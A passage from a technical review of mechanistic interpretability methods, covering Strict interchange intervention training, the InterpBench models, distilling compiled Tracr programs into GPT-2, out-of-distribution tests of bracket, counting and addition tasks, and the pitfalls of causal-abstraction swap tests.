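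where $y_b$ is the correct answer for the base. Strict IIT uses this loss together with the IIT loss and an ordinary loss on the answers. An unaligned part can still contribute a constant, since a swap between task inputs would not change it.

In the original version, each training step swaps one unaligned node. This can miss backup behaviour, in which another node takes over from the swapped one. A later version therefore selects each unaligned node with probability one half and swaps all the selected nodes at once.

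### How Gupta and colleagues build and check their models

InterpBench is a set of 86 small transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained with Strict IIT. For 85 of them, the program is a Tracr-compiled model. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the RASP programs, and the other 59 come from TracrBench. The remaining transformer follows a simplified version of the GPT-2 circuit for completing sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". It is a new six-layer network, not a retrained GPT-2.

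The compiled models play the same role as the teacher in Tracr-Injection, but Strict IIT never compares hidden states. Each attention head in the compiled model is matched to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new transformer, and each MLP layer is matched to the MLP layer at the same depth. The new transformer has up to four heads per layer, usually more than the program needs, and the strictness loss trains the spare heads to have no effect. Training starts from random weights. For the 16 main models, it continued until both aligned and unaligned swaps gave the expected result every time on validation data. Most models took between one and eight hours on a single GPU.

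The weights of the Strict IIT models look much more like those of an ordinary trained network than like compiled weights. Gupta and colleagues report figures for one task, where the KL divergence between the weight distributions of the Strict IIT model and an ordinary one was 0.16, compared with 6.87 between the compiled model and the ordinary one. Their collection of models can therefore serve as a more realistic test of interpretability tools, and they used it to rank several methods for finding circuits.

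To check the models, they measured the effect of each node, which is the share of swaps at that node that change the network's answer. A node outside the program's circuit should have an effect near zero:

| Model | Nodes in the circuit | Nodes outside the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Tracr | high effects | low effects |
| IIT | high effects | often high effects |
| Strict IIT | high effects | almost always zero, 0.09 at most |

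Among the 16 main Strict IIT models, the highest value for an unaligned node was 0.09, in a program that computes the fraction of tokens that are "x". The next highest was 0.04, in a program that extracts the unique tokens from a string, and no other program had an unaligned node above 0.01. In 11 of the 16 models, swaps at each circuit node changed the answer essentially every time.

The IIT models in this comparison also agreed with the program on the aligned swaps. But nodes outside the circuit also affected the answer, an effect that interchange intervention accuracy does not measure. A network can therefore score high on aligned swaps even if it has a second mechanism elsewhere.

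### How often does Strict IIT work?

The 86 published models are the ones that Gupta and colleagues chose to release, so they may make the method look more dependable than it is. In a check on seven tasks with ten random seeds each, the interchange accuracies still had an average standard deviation of about 9 points after 20 passes through the data. The variation depended heavily on the task.

In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) tried to extend the collection with 30 more TracrBench programs. They trained the new models with Strict IIT, reloaded the saved weights and compared each model's answers with its program's on held-out inputs. For 21 of the 30, the trained transformer failed to reproduce the program. One more program did not compile within the time limit, which left eight usable models.

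These failures occurred at the weakest standard of evidence, which only requires the network to give the same answers as the program. Tan and colleagues don't explain them. InterpBench already included almost half of TracrBench's 121 programs, so the remaining ones may have been harder, or the training settings may have suited them badly. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* had more success with a technique from the same paper. It produced 100 variants of each of six programs that check whether a list contains every number from 1 to 10, and all 600 variants reached at least 96% accuracy. But all six programs solve the same task, so this result is only weak evidence that the method works on a wider range of programs.

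Tan and colleagues also found that one released model in the original collection was defective and that 48 others had the same circuit as one of eight models they kept. Many of the TracrBench tasks apply a single function, such as sine, cosine or cube root, to every number in a list, and these tasks can all use the same components. Strict IIT has therefore succeeded on far fewer than 86 different mechanisms.

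### Matching states and matching responses

A low algorithm loss doesn't show that GPT-2 computes one program variable from another, because the variables always agree on ordinary runs. If a swap sets the square-bracket difference to 0 in a run whose brackets give 2, the flag changes in a network that computes it from the difference, but not in one that computes it directly from the brackets. IIT penalises the second network.

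Tracr-Injection's training swaps only what lies outside the program subspace. If we treat the program subspace as the aligned part, this is essentially the strictness loss at a single layer. The training omits the other half of Strict IIT. It never moves an individual program variable from one run to another, so GPT-2 is never trained to give the answer the program would give with that variable changed.

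Vergara-Browne and Soto describe IIT as perhaps the closest earlier work in spirit, and suggest that distilling the compiled model's causal structure might improve their results on unfamiliar inputs. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2021) had already combined distillation with IIT in *Causal Distillation for Language Models*. They distilled a language model by matching hidden states, and added a loss that trains the student to respond to swaps as the teacher does. With this loss, the student had lower perplexity and did better on tests of language understanding, question answering and recognising names. Their teacher was a trained language model, but the same loss could work with a compiled model as the teacher, since that is also a transformer.

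Researchers can also compare responses to changes in the input. In *MCD* (2026), the student answers questions about images and is trained to change its prediction as its teacher does when part of the evidence is removed from the prompt. This is easier to set up because it doesn't require aligning internal states. But a student could match every such change while using different internal steps.

### A swap test for the distilled GPT-2

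Vergara-Browne and Soto do not report an interchange intervention on a program variable, although their linear map $W$ supplies most of what the test needs. The map assigns each variable its own block of outputs. Let $P_v$ be the matrix that keeps the block for variable $v$ and sets all the others to zero. If $h_b$ and $h_s$ are GPT-2's vectors in the base and source runs, the swap is

$$h' = h_b + W^{+} P_v W\,(h_s - h_b), \qquad W^{+} = W^\top (W W^\top)^{-1}.$$

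Applying $W$ to $h'$ gives the source's values for $v$ and the base's values for every other variable. Everything outside the program subspace stays the same. The cosine loss ignores vector length, so the researcher would first have to put the two mapped vectors on a common scale.

The best test pairs are those where both strings are unbalanced but the program should answer "yes" after the swap, so that copying either run's answer would be wrong. These two pairs test different steps of the bracket program:

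| Base | Source | Variable and position | Program's answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| [[() | [](( | square difference, at the answer token | yes |
| )( | (( | round difference, at the first bracket | yes |

In the base string of the first pair, the square brackets have a difference of 2 and the round ones balance. The source has a square difference of 0. Swapping that 0 into the base run makes both differences 0, so the program answers "yes". A network that computes the flag from the raw brackets would still answer "no". The researcher would have to make this swap after the layer that computes the difference and before the one that computes the flag.

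The second pair tests the negative counter. The string ")(" fails only because the difference is −1 at its first bracket. Swapping in the source's difference of 1 there keeps the counter at 0, and the final difference is still 0, so the program answers "yes". If GPT-2 also answers "yes", it computes the counter from the difference, as the program does. If it computed the counter directly from the brackets, it would still answer "no".

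A damaged network might also switch to "yes", so the test needs swaps that should not change the answer. For example, with "[[()" as the base and "[(()" as the source, the swap changes the square difference from 2 to 1, and the program still answers "no". The researcher could get the expected answer for any pair by making the same swap in the compiled model, then report accuracy separately for swaps that should change the answer and swaps that should not. Repeating the test on the plain fine-tuning baseline, with a map fitted after training, would show how much Tracr-Injection added.

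A negative result would be harder to interpret. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) describes a swap test on a 9-billion-weight model that handles images and text. In one example, the base run has an intermediate value of 2 and a second step that adds 3, while the source run has an intermediate value of 12. Moving the 12 into the base run should give 15. None of the 384 swaps, made from 16 pairs at eight depths and three positions, produced the predicted answer, though some changed the output. The model may not follow these steps, or it may hold the value in several tokens, while each swap replaced only one. In the distilled GPT-2, researchers know where training put the variables, so a failure there would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't run the program.

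### Interventions during the training of language models

Much of the recent work that trains on swaps inside language models uses them to find variables rather than to install them. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) learns a subspace that carries a chosen variable, and *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) learns a nonlinear map for features that no linear direction captures. Both use swaps to train the map that locates the variable, which can improve a test of a model's mechanism but doesn't make the model follow a program.

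Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) did change the model itself in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*. They trained pretrained language models to report their own internal signals, such as how strongly a neuron responded to a given word. The task is a very simple program that copies one variable to the output. A researcher can easily check whether the report depends on the neuron by overwriting the neuron and seeing whether the report changes.

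After ordinary fine-tuning on the correct values, the models' reports closely tracked the neuron's value on new text. But when Tang and colleagues overwrote neurons in later layers at earlier words, the reports were almost unrelated to the new values. The models had learned to predict the neuron's value from other information in the text. Signals in early layers, close to the question, were an exception, and the correlation between the reports and the new values was as high as 0.86.

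They then overwrote the signal during training with random values and trained the model to report those:

$$\mathcal{L} = w\,\mathcal{L}_{natural} + (1 - w)\,\mathcal{L}_{inserted} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{KL}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{natural}$ measures errors on untouched runs, $\mathcal{L}_{inserted}$ measures errors on the inserted values, and $\mathcal{L}_{KL}$ keeps the model's predictions close to the original model's, as in Tracr-Injection. Training with these terms fixed most of the problem, especially in the middle layers, and hardly affected accuracy on untouched runs. The advantage over ordinary fine-tuning was larger on text unlike the training data, such as Bengali.

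The result is the best evidence so far that interventions during training can make a pretrained language model depend on a chosen internal value. It falls well short of installing an algorithm, because the inserted values were random numbers rather than states from another input, and the model only had to report a value, not compute with it. The skill also did not transfer to neurons or layers left out of training. With a fixed amount of data, the models could learn roughly two layers or ten neurons at once, and learning more of them required more data. A bracket program with 30 variables might likewise need separate swaps for each step.

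No one appears to have published an attempt to use Strict IIT on a full pretrained language model. InterpBench's models are all small, start from random weights and perform a single task. In a pretrained model, the computation for a task is spread much more widely. Gupta and colleagues measured node effects in the smallest GPT-2 on the sentence-completion task, leaving out the first MLP layer. Nodes in the published circuit had an average effect of only 0.028, against 0.009 for the rest, and some nodes outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it. Training every unaligned head to have no effect on the task would mean removing much of this spread-out computation, while a separate loss preserved what those heads do on ordinary text.

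Aligning the program with directions in the residual stream may be easier than aligning it with whole heads, because a head could then serve both the program and ordinary language. Gupta and colleagues suggest training on subspaces as a next step. Tracr-Injection already provides such a subspace, so researchers could add swaps of individual variables to its training and use the compiled model's answers as targets.

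## What do unfamiliar inputs reveal about shortcuts?

A shortcut only has to fit the training data, so unfamiliar inputs can expose it. Testing on them is easier than swapping individual program variables in the distilled GPT-2, an experiment nobody has published. Vergara-Browne and Soto tested their models on nine kinds of input that were left out of training. They expected Tracr-Injection to generalise to some extent on inputs the compiled model supports, and to fail on the rest.

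### Nine tests outside the training range

| Task | Unfamiliar input | Does the compiled model support it? | Tracr-Injection | Plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | Balanced strings with the last bracket removed | Yes | 96.6% | 75.3% |
| Addition | A carry that passes through every column, as in 299 + 1 | Yes | 47.8% | 49.1% |
| Counting | Only x's, from 1 to 40 of them | Yes | 21.9% | 33.3% |
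| Counting | Every y replaced by z | Yes | 4.6% | 3.0% |
| Brackets | Up to 90 brackets, against 30 in training | Unclear | 98.5% | 88.6% |
| Brackets | A fourth type, "<>" | No | 99.1% | 84.3% |
| Addition | Four-digit numbers | No | 0.9% | 6.6% |
| Addition | Decimals | No | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Counting | 41 to 120 letters, against 40 in training | No | 2.8% | 3.5% |

The compiled model would score 100% on each of the four supported tests. The distilled model comes close on one and does worse than the baseline on two.

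The distilled model fails most clearly when z's replace the y's. The counting program selects the positions that hold an "x" and counts them, so the other letters don't affect its answer. The model gets 99.2% of familiar strings right but only 4.6% after the replacement, so its answers must depend on the y's. It might, for instance, subtract the number of y's from the length of the string. That gives 3 for "x x y x", which is right, and 4 for "x x z x", which is wrong. But this method would also work on strings of x's alone, and the model gets most of those wrong, so it can't be the whole explanation.

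The x-only test has only 40 possible strings, so the baseline's 11-point lead amounts to four or five strings, and another random seed might reverse it. Neither score corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 40. Vergara-Browne and Soto may have scored individual tokens, but they don't say whether they did.

GPT-2's bracket scores are high in every row, even for a bracket type that the program lacks, and its addition and counting scores are low in every row. If it ran the three programs, its scores would be high in the supported rows and follow the compiled model's mistakes in the others. Vergara-Browne and Soto call this a big limitation. They conclude that the model does not seem to represent the same variables on inputs radically unlike its training data, but a string of 20 x's is not a radical change.

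### What can the bracket scores show?

The 96.6% accuracy on almost-balanced strings is weaker evidence than it looks. Removing a bracket from a balanced string always unbalances it, so a model that always answered "no" would score 100%. The distilled model doesn't always answer "no", since it gets 99.9% of familiar strings right and half of those are balanced, but it could still be biased towards "no" on unusual strings. It could also reject these strings by their length, because they all have an odd number of brackets and a balanced string always has an even number.

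The test also covers only part of the program. The last bracket of a balanced string is always a closing one, so removing it leaves one bracket open but never makes a bracket close too early, and the negative counters stay at 0. A fairer test would mix these almost-balanced strings with balanced ones of similar length and with strings like ")(". Still, the baseline accepted about a quarter of the almost-balanced strings, so Tracr-Injection did change how GPT-2 judges them.

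It is unclear which group the triple-length test belongs to. Vergara-Browne and Soto used strings of up to 90 brackets. They say the compiled model can handle 90 tokens, but also that it cannot support this test. The 90-token limit may include the words of the question. If so, the 11 tokens besides the brackets in their worked example would leave room for 79 brackets, and the compiled model could handle most of the test but not the longest strings.

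The fourth bracket type shows why a high score can be poor evidence. The compiled model has no counter for "<" and ">". If it treats them like the words of the question, it ignores them and judges each string by the other three types:

| String | Correct answer | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|
| []<> | yes | yes |
| [< | no | no |
| []< | no | yes |

We can tell whether GPT-2 follows the program only from strings like "[]<", whose one fault is in the new angle brackets. A model that followed the program would get these wrong. They are probably rare in the test, because a random unbalanced string usually also has a fault in one of the three known bracket types. GPT-2 could therefore score 99.1% either by ignoring the new brackets, as the program would, or by matching them correctly some other way. It saw many angle brackets in pretraining and may represent them much like the other kinds.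 That would make the model more useful, but it would not be evidence that it runs the installed program.

### Agreement is a better measure than accuracy

A better measure is how often the distilled model gives the same answer as the compiled model, including when the compiled model is wrong. If $g(x)$ is the student's answer to input $x$ and $f(x)$ is the compiled model's, then over $n$ test inputs

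$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \mathbb{1}\big[g(x) = f(x)\big].$$

On supported inputs, the compiled model is correct, so agreeing with it is the same as being accurate. On other inputs, the test is whether GPT-2 makes the same mistakes as the compiled model, since different methods of reaching the right answer usually go wrong in different ways. Suppose a compiled adder reads only the last three digits of each number, so that it answers 579 for 1234 + 2345. If GPT-2 also answered 579, that would be hard to explain unless it was running the same program. If it answered 3579, it would be correct but would not be running that program.

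Comparing the student's mistakes with the compiled model's may be meaningless on inputs the compiled model cannot encode, such as a position beyond its maximum length. Shared mistakes are also weaker evidence on yes-or-no tasks, where there is only one way to be wrong. Researchers would have to check whether the baseline agrees with the compiled model as often as the student does, in case the agreement only reflects a shared preference for one answer.

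The kind of error can be informative even without a compiled model. Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024), in *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, trained small transformers to copy strings of a's and b's, to exchange the two letters, or to reverse the string. The training strings had either 21 to 30 or 31 to 40 letters. On all three tasks, exact-match accuracy collapsed once strings exceeded the training length. When copying or exchanging letters, the networks mostly began correctly but stopped too soon, whereas their reversed strings were wrong from the start. The distilled GPT-2's wrong counts could be close to the correct count, equal to the length of the whole string, or numbers common in training, and each would point to a different cause.

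### Why can supervising every step still fail?

Tracr-Injection trains GPT-2 on the program's variables as well as its answers, yet the model generalises poorly. Shaw and colleagues found the same problem in a much more favourable setting, using programs written in ALTA, their language for compiling loops into transformers. The task was parity, or deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. They trained on strings of up to 20 bits and tested on strings of 21 to 40.

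They wrote three programs for the task. Two pass a running parity from left to right, one position per layer. One of these finds the left neighbour by looking one place back, and the other by looking up the neighbour's position number. The third program uses a single layer, in which an attention head counts the 1s and the MLP looks up whether that count is odd.

Shaw and colleagues ran each program on the training strings and recorded every variable before and after each MLP. They trained an MLP to reproduce these records, known as execution traces, and compiled all the other weights. The attention was therefore correct from the start, and the MLP received the right value of every variable at every step. They also trained eight ordinary transformers on the answers alone.

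| Training | Up to 20 bits | 21 to 40 bits | More than 20 ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces, looking one place back | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Traces, using position numbers | 100% | 52% | 51% |
| Traces, counting the 1s | 100% | 78% | 50% |
| Answers only, eight transformers | 100% | 49–65% | 48–52% |

Guessing would score 50%. Every network was perfect on the training lengths, but only one generalised fully. The network that counts the 1s did fairly well on longer strings because many of them contain 20 or fewer 1s, but it failed on higher counts.

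The transformers trained only on answers behaved much like the counting program, at least when they used relative positions. On strings with well over 20 ones, they always gave the same answer, so their accuracy alternated between 0 and 100% with the true parity.

### Programs that the training data does not pin down

Shaw and colleagues explain these results by asking which parts of a program the training data uses. An ALTA program's rules are minimal for a training set if deleting any rule, or any condition within a rule, would change the output on some training example. The counting program needs a separate rule for each number of 1s, such as "if the count is 23, the parity is odd". No string of 20 bits triggers that rule, so deleting it changes no training output, and the full program is not minimal.

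Two theorems connect this idea to training. Let $\hat\theta$ be the compiled MLP weights, $\theta$ the weights in training, and $z_n$ the encoded variables in training example $n$. The loss is

$$L(\theta) = \alpha \lVert\theta\rVert_1 + \sum_n \big\lVert f_\theta(z_n) - f_{\hat\theta}(z_n)\big\rVert_1,$$

where the sum measures errors in reproducing the program's steps and the other term is a small penalty on large weights. If the rules are not minimal, the compiled weights are not a strict optimum, even locally. At least one nonzero weight has no effect on any training output, so shrinking it lowers the penalty at no cost. If the rules are minimal and $\alpha < 1$, a small change to any single compiled weight makes the loss worse.

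The guarantee applies to one weight at a time, only near the compiled solution, and does not ensure that training will find that solution. It still predicted the outcome of the parity experiments well. When Shaw and colleagues deleted the unused parts of each program and compiled the rest, the reduced programs generalised in the same way as the networks trained on traces. The program that looks one place back has only seven rules, and short strings use all of them.

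Other programs pass this check too. The ALTA addition program applies the same rules to every column, so it still works on numbers of any length when reduced to the rules needed for sums of up to three digits. The reduced program for SCAN, the benchmark of commands and actions, solves the hardest test sets perfectly. But ordinary transformers trained on SCAN answers scored at most 13% on those test sets, even with up to 256 encoder and 256 decoder layers. A network trained only on answers may therefore fail to learn an algorithm even when the training data is sufficient to specify it.

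### An inference about the counting failures

The same reasoning may explain why the distilled GPT-2 counts so badly on unfamiliar strings, although nobody has tested this. Tracr's counting method resembles the counting program for parity, since both need a separate MLP entry for each count. The random training strings contain few very low or very high counts, so training rarely uses those entries. Strings of only x's use each count from 1 to 40 exactly once, including the rare ones. Strings of more than 40 letters may need counts that never occurred in training.

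This does not explain the test with z's, where the counts are familiar but the letter is not. The program has to recognise when a token is not an x, and y is the only other letter in the training strings. When Shaw and colleagues reduce a program, they also remove its starting values for tokens that never occur in training. By analogy, nothing in Tracr-Injection's training determines how GPT-2 should encode a z within a string it has to count.

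The theorems do not cover GPT-2, because Tracr-Injection changes every weight and uses a different loss. But no loss can correct a step that never affects a training example. GPT-2 also gets less help than the parity networks did, because it has to learn the attention as well as the rules. Shaw and colleagues proposed training a transformer with no compiled weights to hold the program's variables in a form that a linear classifier can read, and Tracr-Injection is very close to that proposal.

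Researchers could check this explanation by repeating the training with counts drawn evenly from 0 to 40 and with many different filler letters. If the distilled model then handled x-only strings and a letter it had never seen in the task, the original failure would have come from the data. If it still failed, the losses or GPT-2 itself would be the more likely cause.

The bracket results fit this account less well. Strings of up to 90 brackets need many entries in the compiled checker's lookup tables that strings of 30 rarely or never use, yet GPT-2 scored 98.5%. It may compare the two kinds of bracket more directly, perhaps through the fraction of each, as the original Shuffle-Dyck program by Weiss and colleagues did. If so, its success on long strings would be evidence that the compiled program does not describe how GPT-2 works.

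### Which programs do transformers tend to learn?

Vergara-Browne and Soto suggest that some algorithms may be inherently harder to learn, and point to a conjecture by Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*. It holds that a transformer trained on an algorithmic task is likely to generalise to longer inputs under three conditions:

- A single transformer can solve the task at every length.
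- The solution is a simple program in RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP.
- The training data is varied enough that no shorter program fits it.

RASP-L allows only small whole numbers. A program can compare positions or move to a neighbouring one, but it cannot do other arithmetic with them. For example, a program cannot halve a position, because position vectors learned on short inputs give no natural way to do this on longer ones.

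Zhou and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on seven tasks. The networks generalised to longer inputs on the four tasks with simple RASP-L programs. These were listing the numbers between two endpoints, finding the most frequent symbol, sorting, and copying a string without repeats. The networks failed on addition, parity and copying a string with repeats. Even on the easy tasks, the training lengths had to vary. Networks trained on lists of up to 60 numbers were nearly perfect up to 150, but those trained on lists of a single length did not generalise at all.

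The conjecture roughly fits the three algorithms in Tracr-Injection. Checking brackets only requires comparing counts, as does finding the most frequent symbol. Counting letters requires the exact value, and Zhou and colleagues argue that a network cannot be expected to learn sums that generalise beyond the sizes in training. Addition requires matching up digits by position. But with only three algorithms, many explanations would fit. Zhou and colleagues also use the conjecture to predict which tasks generalise, and do not claim that the networks' weights implement the RASP-L program.

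In random sums, a carry rarely passes through many columns. Zhou and colleagues therefore tested sums such as 381 + 619, where it passes through every column. Networks that wrote the answer in the usual order failed on 50-digit sums of this kind, even with added markers showing which digits belong together. When the researchers varied the training sums so that all carry-chain lengths were equally common, the networks began to generalise to these long-carry sums. Writing the answer backwards also helped, because each carry then depends only on digits the network has already handled.

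It is less clear what makes a program "simple" for a transformer. Zhou and colleagues propose that networks learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the data. But in Shaw and colleagues' parity experiments, networks trained on answers behaved like a reduced program that counts, which has 31 rules, rather than one that looks one place back, which has 7. The counting program needs only one layer, and Shaw and colleagues suspect that training favors programs that need fewer layers. That would make a long chain of steps harder to install.

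Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) explain these shallow solutions theoretically in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*. An automaton updates its state after reading each symbol, so running it step by step on $T$ symbols takes $T$ steps. They call a network a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than $T$. They prove that a depth proportional to $\log T$ is always enough for an automaton with finitely many states, and that a fixed depth is enough for many of them. In their experiments, GPT-2-like networks with up to 16 layers learned all 19 automata tested on strings of 100 symbols, with over 99% accuracy in the best of 20 runs.

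A shortcut in this sense can be correct on every input, unlike the shortcuts discussed so far, but the version a network learns may still fail on unfamiliar inputs. On parity, the networks trained by Liu and colleagues became less accurate as the share of 1s moved away from the 50% they had seen in training. This would happen if they counted the 1s and then looked up whether the count was odd or even, but hadn't learned the answer for every count. Recurrent networks, which update a state at each symbol, remained perfectly accurate. So did transformers that wrote down the state after each step and favoured recent symbols.

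The bracket and letter-counting programs would be shortcuts as Liu and colleagues define them, because they compute every count in parallel in a fixed number of layers. A student that learned these programs faithfully on the training data could still fail on counts missing from that data.

### Coin flips on cascading carries

Both models score close to 50% on cascading carries, which suggests guessing. The one-column lookahead that Baeumel and colleagues described would produce such scores, because the tens digits in 299 + 1 sum to 9. In their tests, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B did well on three sets of 100 sums where looking one column ahead was enough, and did poorly on the two sets where the tens digits summed to 9.

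Baeumel and colleagues calculate that guessing in these cases would give the right first digit 97.4% of the time, close to the two models' accuracy. But they treat all 19 possible column sums as equally likely, although a sum of 9 is the most common and occurs for one digit pair in ten. For random digits, the figure should be about 95%. The two models scored between 94.6% and 98.0%, so they did slightly better than the rule in most conditions.

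The distilled GPT-2 happens to match this rule's accuracy on both kinds of sum, getting 95.0% of familiar sums right and about half of the cascading ones. The idea that it uses the rule is an inference from these two numbers, and Vergara-Browne and Soto do not suggest it. The model's wrong answers would help to check the idea, because missing the carry into the hundreds in 299 + 1 gives 200, which is 100 too low.

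If the baseline were guessing whenever a carry passes through a 9 in the tens column, it would lose about 2 points on the familiar sums, because around 4% of them involve such a carry. It loses only 0.3, so the cascading test must differ from the training data in some other way, perhaps by including numbers above 450. That difference could have lowered both scores, which makes the test poor evidence about carrying.

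### Other ways to carry

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose a different account based on Qwen3-4B, which they had add three ten-digit numbers. They argue that the model estimates a continuous quantity and rounds it down to get the carry. If $r_j$ is the sum of the digits $j$ columns to the right, the quantity is

$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \dots$$

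and the correct carry is $\lfloor \Phi \rfloor$. With a small error in the estimate, the model would go wrong mainly when $\Phi$ is close to a whole number. The observed errors followed this pattern, and the best fit gave the estimate a standard deviation of about 0.05. When Wen and colleagues pushed the model's internal state along a direction linked to the carry, the output digit changed, and it took a smaller push in cases near a threshold.

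Some sums can tell this account apart from a one-column lookahead. The error rates below, for the carry into the hundreds, use the value fitted to Qwen3-4B and are only illustrative:

| Sum | $\Phi$ | Column procedure | One-column lookahead | Noisy rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 + 1 | 1.00 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 159 + 149 | 1.08 | 0% | 50% | about 5% |
| 150 + 140 | 0.90 | 0% | 50% | about 2% |

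A sum like 299 + 1 can show that a model doesn't carry properly, but not what it does instead. The other two sums could help identify the method it uses.

Wen and colleagues' results also give a reason for caution about reading variables from a network. A linear probe recovered the carry from Qwen3-4B with 96.8% accuracy, although by their account the model never computes a carry column by column. The probes' carry readings were also less reliable than their column-sum readings. Wen and colleagues got 96.0% of digits right when they combined a probe's reading of the column sum with the true carry, but only 90.5% when they combined the true column sum with a probe's reading of the carry.

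A mechanism can differ from the textbook procedure and still be general. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes Feucht and colleagues' finding that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same base-10 addition mechanism for months, weekdays and times of day. The mechanism combines several circular representations of a number, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) used interventions to identify separate circuits for different digit positions. A pretrained model may therefore already have a workable way to add, which a distilled program would have to replace or coexist with.

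Some trained networks do store explicit carries. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small transformer trained on multiplication stored the incoming carry at a space placed before each digit of the answer. According to the paper, large pretrained models lack such a carry because their training data never forced them to learn one. The addition data in Tracr-Injection has a similar weakness, since a model that guessed whenever the tens digits added up to 9 would still get about 95% of the sums right.

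## How far can a test of mechanism be trusted?

Testing a model on unfamiliar inputs can show that it isn't running the program, but a model that does well may be using some other general method. Intervening on the model's internal states should give stronger evidence, because the program determines a specific answer for each intervention. Yet a network can give all of those answers without running the program, and researchers disagree about how much this matters.

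### When the alignment does the computing

To swap a program variable, a researcher first needs a map $\phi$ that translates the network's state into separate slots, one for each variable. The swap replaces one slot and translates the result back:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big([\phi(h_s)]_v,\ [\phi(h_b)]_{\text{rest}}\big),$$

where $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the states in the base and source runs and $v$ is the slot for the swapped variable. If $\phi$ is linear, the swap only moves the state along a fixed set of directions. But the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible map, and a complicated one can do the program's work itself.

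*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a small task in which a program must decide whether two pairs of items both match or both differ. The program checks each pair and then compares the two results. A network could instead compute the answer directly from all four items. This network also records whether the first pair matches but never uses the record, much like a GPT-2 that stores bracket counts but doesn't use them. Overwriting the record in a simple swap doesn't change the network's answer, which shows that the network doesn't run the program.

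A cleverer map hides the problem. Let the first slot hold the record, and let the second hold a 1 if the record equals the answer and a 0 if it does not. The second slot then always shows whether the second pair matches, which is exactly the program's other variable. In this swap, both pairs match in the base run and the first pair differs in the source run:

| Step | First value | Second value |
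|---|---|---|
| Network's state in the base run (record, answer) | 1 | 1 |
| Translated into slots (first pair, second pair) | 1 | 1 |
| After the source's 0 replaces the first slot | 0 | 1 |
| Translated back (record, answer) | 0 | 0 |

The network now answers "no", as the program would. But the network compared nothing. The translation back overwrote its answer.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that under quite general conditions such a map exists for any network that solves a task and any program that gives the same answers, which makes the program an abstraction of the network. The possible inputs must be countable, as strings of text are, and the program's variables must fit into the network's layers in the right order. The proof relies mainly on two further assumptions. Different inputs must never produce the same state in any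 layer, so the state always contains enough information to calculate any program variable. And in every layer, some state must lead to each possible answer, so there is always a state to which the map can send a swapped state.

The experiments go further than the theorem, because they include networks that cannot do the task. Sutter and colleagues used the Pythia language models, with 31 to 410 million weights, and sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The program's one variable records the order in which the names appear. With a flexible nonlinear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% in untrained models of every size, whose weights were random. With linear maps, by contrast, interchange intervention accuracy in the largest model rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. It sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy on the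 task, so even a linear map may have learned part of the task.

The type of map can also affect where a variable seems to be. In a three-layer network trained on the matching-pairs task, linear maps found the program's variables in the early layers but much less clearly in the third, while nonlinear maps found them almost perfectly in all three.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. In their view, a network that passes under some map does implement the program in a minimal sense, because the map lets a researcher control the network as the program predicts. But they argue that a good explanation must also predict what the network will do on new inputs. A contrived map is unlikely to help, because it has little to do with how the network handles unfamiliar inputs.

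Sutter and colleagues' results partly support this reply. Their maps worked on new sentences containing familiar names, but accuracy was low when the training and test sentences used different names. New test examples may therefore not be enough to catch an overfitted map. They also have to differ from the training examples in some way that is irrelevant to the program.

The two sides still disagree about linear maps. Geiger and colleagues say that nobody has found a variable in a pretrained large language model that is causally active and stored nonlinearly. They also cite Huang and colleagues, who used variables located with linear maps to help predict a model's behaviour on altered versions of a task. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks do store some concepts nonlinearly, and say there is no principled way to decide how complex a map may be.

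A researcher testing a distilled GPT-2 can mostly avoid this dispute. Tracr-Injection produces a linear map during training, before any swap test, and fits it to the compiled model's states rather than to swap results. If GPT-2 passes with that map unchanged, the theorem does not easily explain its success. The risk returns if the researcher gets a poor result and then keeps training the map until GPT-2 passes.

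### A swap that activates an unused pathway

Linear maps can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that swapping a single direction can change a network's answer as expected even if the network never uses that direction to carry the variable.

Let $v$ be a direction of length 1, and let $h_b$ and $h_s$ be the base and source states. Swapping along $v$ gives

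$$h' = h_b + \big(v^\top h_s - v^\top h_b\big)\,v.$$

The trouble comes when $v$ is a mixture of two perpendicular directions,

$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}\,(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}}).$$

The disconnected direction differs between the two inputs but affects no later layer. The dormant direction could change the answer, but it has the same value on both inputs, so it normally doesn't make the model's answers differ.

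An example with two coordinates shows the effect. Let the first be disconnected and the second dormant, with a base state of (0, 0) and a source state of (4, 0). Swapping along the diagonal moves the base state to (2, 2). Later layers ignore the first coordinate but respond to the second, which now has a value that neither input produced. The answer changes, so the swap appears to have transferred a variable. Replacing the whole state would give (4, 0) and leave the answer unchanged. It is therefore a warning sign when swapping a subspace changes the answer but swapping the whole state does not. Shalev Merin's experiment on countries and capitals included this comparison.

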